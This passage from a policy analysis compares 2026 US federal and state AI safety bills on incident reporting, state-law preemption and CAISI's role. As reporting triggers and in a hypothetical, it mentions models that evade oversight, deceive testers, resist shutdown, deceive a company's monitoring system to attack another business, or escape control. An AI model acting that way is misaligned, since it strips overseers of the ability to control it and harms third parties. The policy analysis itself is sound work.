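The bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for their own use of AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and could sue developers for violations.

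California could argue that its duties are not "new" and therefore survive, because they have applied since January 2026. The sponsors plainly intend otherwise, but a court might give more weight to the text than to their summary.

The clause also has no end date, whereas the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have protected whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill has no such protection. State protections for employees would probably remain in force, because the clause concerns disclosure by developers, not their employees.

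### The bill's status

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July, and no later action appears to be public. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

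### Reports on dangerous capabilities

The AI Incident Reporting Act covers capabilities as well as incidents. Representative Moran, a Republican, is its only sponsor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would decide which models and developers to cover, using capability or other thresholds. A covered developer would have seven days to report any of the following:

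- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its testers or resist shutdown;
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it;
- abilities that could seriously help hackers or people making weapons of mass destruction;
- evidence that a model can automate or greatly speed up AI research, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
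- a near miss in which only luck, and not the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm.

None of these duties depends on release, so they would apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The provision on AI research may have a loophole, because it applies when a model shows the ability "when unprompted". Engineers normally tell a model what to work on, so a company could argue that even a model doing most of its research had been prompted to do so.

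Moran's bill gives reporting companies much more protection than the FRONTIER Act does. Governments could not use a report to regulate the company that filed it or to bring an enforcement action against it, and courts could not admit the report as evidence against the company. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm, and could punish the company for the underlying conduct if they found independent evidence. American pilots have similar protection when they report to NASA, but reports under Moran's bill would be compulsory, with fines of up to $2 million a day.

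The bill would leave state laws in place, so at first it would add a federal report to those the states require. California could accept the federal report instead of its own, since the federal deadline of seven days is shorter than the state's fifteen. New York and Illinois might not consider it equivalent, because they allow only 72 hours.

### The Senate in September and October

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework of principles, not yet a bill, on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards, and government and outside testers would test models continuously. Developers would publicly disclose risks and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model improves itself or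 other models without human instruction.

Cantwell has not decided on the penalties or the deadlines. Continuous testing could begin during training, in which case officials would know that a run was under way, but the published account does not mention notifying them of runs.

A week earlier, on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Press accounts described the bill as requiring safety reviews, which might or might not include notice of a training run. The objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it.

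Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord the same day. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators might not manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

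The table compares the three proposals whose terms are clear enough.

| | Notice of a training run | Risks found before release | Incidents | Release of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Summaries every three months | Within 72 hours | Public report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Within 7 days for listed capabilities | Within 7 days | No separate report |
| Cantwell's framework | Not mentioned | Public disclosure, timing undecided | Yes, deadline undecided | Independent audits, timing undecided |

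### What the law should leave voluntary

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed making some disclosures mandatory and leaving others voluntary. The Commerce Department would lead, with CAISI as the government's hub of AI expertise. The law would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research and to report incidents. Companies would voluntarily publish data on the progress of that research and on general capabilities.

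IFP was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP sets five tests for any policy. The policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if automated research proves less dangerous than feared. It should also avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

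These tests support the compulsory half of the proposal, because a company's plan for managing a serious risk is closely tied to the harm and takes little effort to describe. They also count against a broad duty to hand over research data, which would cover much harmless work and give officials commercially valuable material.

But they do not support leaving all research data to voluntary publication. Under a voluntary rule, a company that reveals how quickly its research is speeding up, and why, helps rivals that reveal nothing. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Companies may be least willing to publish the data that officials most need.

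IFP's own plan for pacing also depends on such data. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage companies that crossed one to move staff and computing power to safer work, so someone would have to know when a company had crossed a threshold. IFP writes that judging the risks "requires more than just open letters and private studies from AI companies". Voluntary publication can also come late. OpenAI published its loss figures about nine months after its progress had sped up.

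A better approach would separate public from confidential disclosure. The law could require developers to report a few measures of research automation confidentially to CAISI, such as the share of experiments that AI agents design and run. Companies could decide whether to publish anything more. Every developer would then face the same requirements, and rivals would learn nothing from the reports.

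None of IFP's 23 recommendations calls for developers to notify the government of individual training runs. IFP wants BIS to track sales of American chips and intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power. Both measures could help officials detect a large run, especially abroad, but a domestic developer could report its own run sooner and more accurately.

### One developer's filings

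A hypothetical American developer is in the top tier in 2027, when all three state laws will apply. It starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in March. On 2 June, staff using the model internally discover that it can break into well-defended networks. In July, the model deceives the company's monitoring system and attacks another business. The developer concludes that this is a critical safety incident under all the laws.

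The table compares the required filings, assuming the FRONTIER Act is fully in operation and replaces the state duties. Brackets show the number of filings.

| Event | Current law | FRONTIER Act | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run starts | Company details already on file in New York and Illinois (2) | Company details already on file with Commerce (1) | 1 |
| Staff find the capability | Next summaries of internal risk to three states (3) | Next summary to Commerce (1) | 2 |
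| Incident | Reports to California, New York and two Illinois bodies (4) | Report to Commerce (1) | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Neither column contains a notice that the run has started. The quarterly summaries may also arrive too late to help. If the developer sent its last summary on 1 June, the next would be due on 1 September, after the attack. Moran's bill would have required a report by 9 June.

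The FRONTIER Act has another way to get urgent news to the government, but only in the top tier. An outside assessor who decides that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds must tell Commerce within seven days. The developer then has 21 days to send Commerce its response. No state currently requires either report, so they would not duplicate existing work. They might have warned officials before the July attack if the assessor had learned of the discovery. The developer must give the assessor information on request, but the bill does not expressly require it to volunteer such a finding.

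The FRONTIER Act would leave reporting duties under other laws in place. If the developer planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission of the run, and it might owe the AI Office an incident report. It might also have to report the attack to CISA once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, and to investors if the losses were large. CISA could accept the report to Commerce in place of a separate one, since both are due within 72 hours, but only if the two agencies signed an agreement, which the Act does not require. The Act also leaves the voluntary process run by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA unchanged.

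The savings depend on how courts read the clause about state laws. If they decided that existing state duties were not "new", the developer would owe all nine state filings and the three federal ones, for a total of 12, and the bill would have added a recipient instead of reducing the number to one.

Under the bill, some documents would still go to several recipients. A large developer would have to send its redacted audit report to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and every state attorney general who had opted in. Sending the extra copies would take little effort, but a state attorney general who received one could sue. The bill would limit overlapping lawsuits by pausing a state's case while the US Attorney General pursued the same violation.

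### Whether CAISI should both test and enforce

Companies that now show CAISI their unfinished safeguards and known weaknesses might volunteer less if the same agency could fine them, and CAISI would find it hard to prove that they had withheld anything.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by dividing the powers. The Under Secretary would receive reports and write rules, attorneys general would sue, and only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. CAISI could continue testing by agreement.

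The separation is weaker in practice, because CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department. When the head of BIS defended the export controls on Anthropic, he told Congress that CAISI does the department's risk assessments. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the department had published relevant methods, the Secretary would need a technical assessment before making the finding for a final suspension order. CAISI is the obvious body to write that assessment. If a company showed CAISI a weakness, the department could later cite it in an order.

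There are good arguments for having one office handle both testing and enforcement. Few officials can test a frontier model, and dividing those officials between two offices might leave both short of expertise. An enforcer has to rely on what companies say if it has no testers of its own. Testers without legal powers can lose access to a model, as the British institute did with Mythos 5.1. Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, which suggests that oversight backed by penalties doesn't necessarily discourage reporting.

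But a bank inspector mostly examines existing records, while CAISI's most useful work has depended on engineers explaining things that weren't in any record. On balance, given the incentives involved and experience in other industries, CAISI should test models and help interpret reports, and a different office should decide on penalties.

The protection in Moran's bill could make the division credible if Congress extended it to voluntary tests. Officials could use what CAISI learned to stop an imminent danger, but not to fine the company. They could still punish a violation that the company had disclosed to CAISI if they found other evidence of it.

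### Staff, politics and state powers

CAISI's $10 million budget is small for the government's main source of AI expertise, and IFP wants Congress to raise it to at least $84 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the new work to the Under Secretary, so another office could end up short of money instead. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many rules and reporting systems the office would have to complete within 180 days. The bill lets the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration.

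Supporters can reply that there are few developers and that outside assessors would do much of the detailed work. Fifteen large developers would send only 60 summaries of internal risk a year, which a small team could read. This argument is weaker for the first six months, when the office would have to hire staff, consult the public and write three sets of rules at once. CISA has already spent more than four years on a single incident-reporting rule.

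An administration could also use a single recipient as a political weapon. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August that the administration treated new models unpredictably and used opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

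The bill would create a procedure for emergency orders. Before suspending a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of such a risk except through this procedure.

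This would have improved on the June letter to Anthropic, which did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. But a provisional order could last 45 days, longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issued a final order. The Secretary could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control.

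Opponents of overriding state laws fear that Congress will replace them with weaker ones. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, DLA Piper reports. The July bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways, including its definition of an incident and its requirement for outside assessors. States would lose more by giving up their power to respond to new problems. New York's AI office, for example, could no longer write its own rules requiring more information after an incident. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules but not strengthen them.

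The bill could also leave a period with no working incident-reporting system. Its ban on state requirements has no delayed start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports, and might take longer. If a model escaped its developer's control in the third month, states might be unable to enforce their reporting laws, and the federal channel might not exist yet. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until Commerce could receive the report that replaced it.
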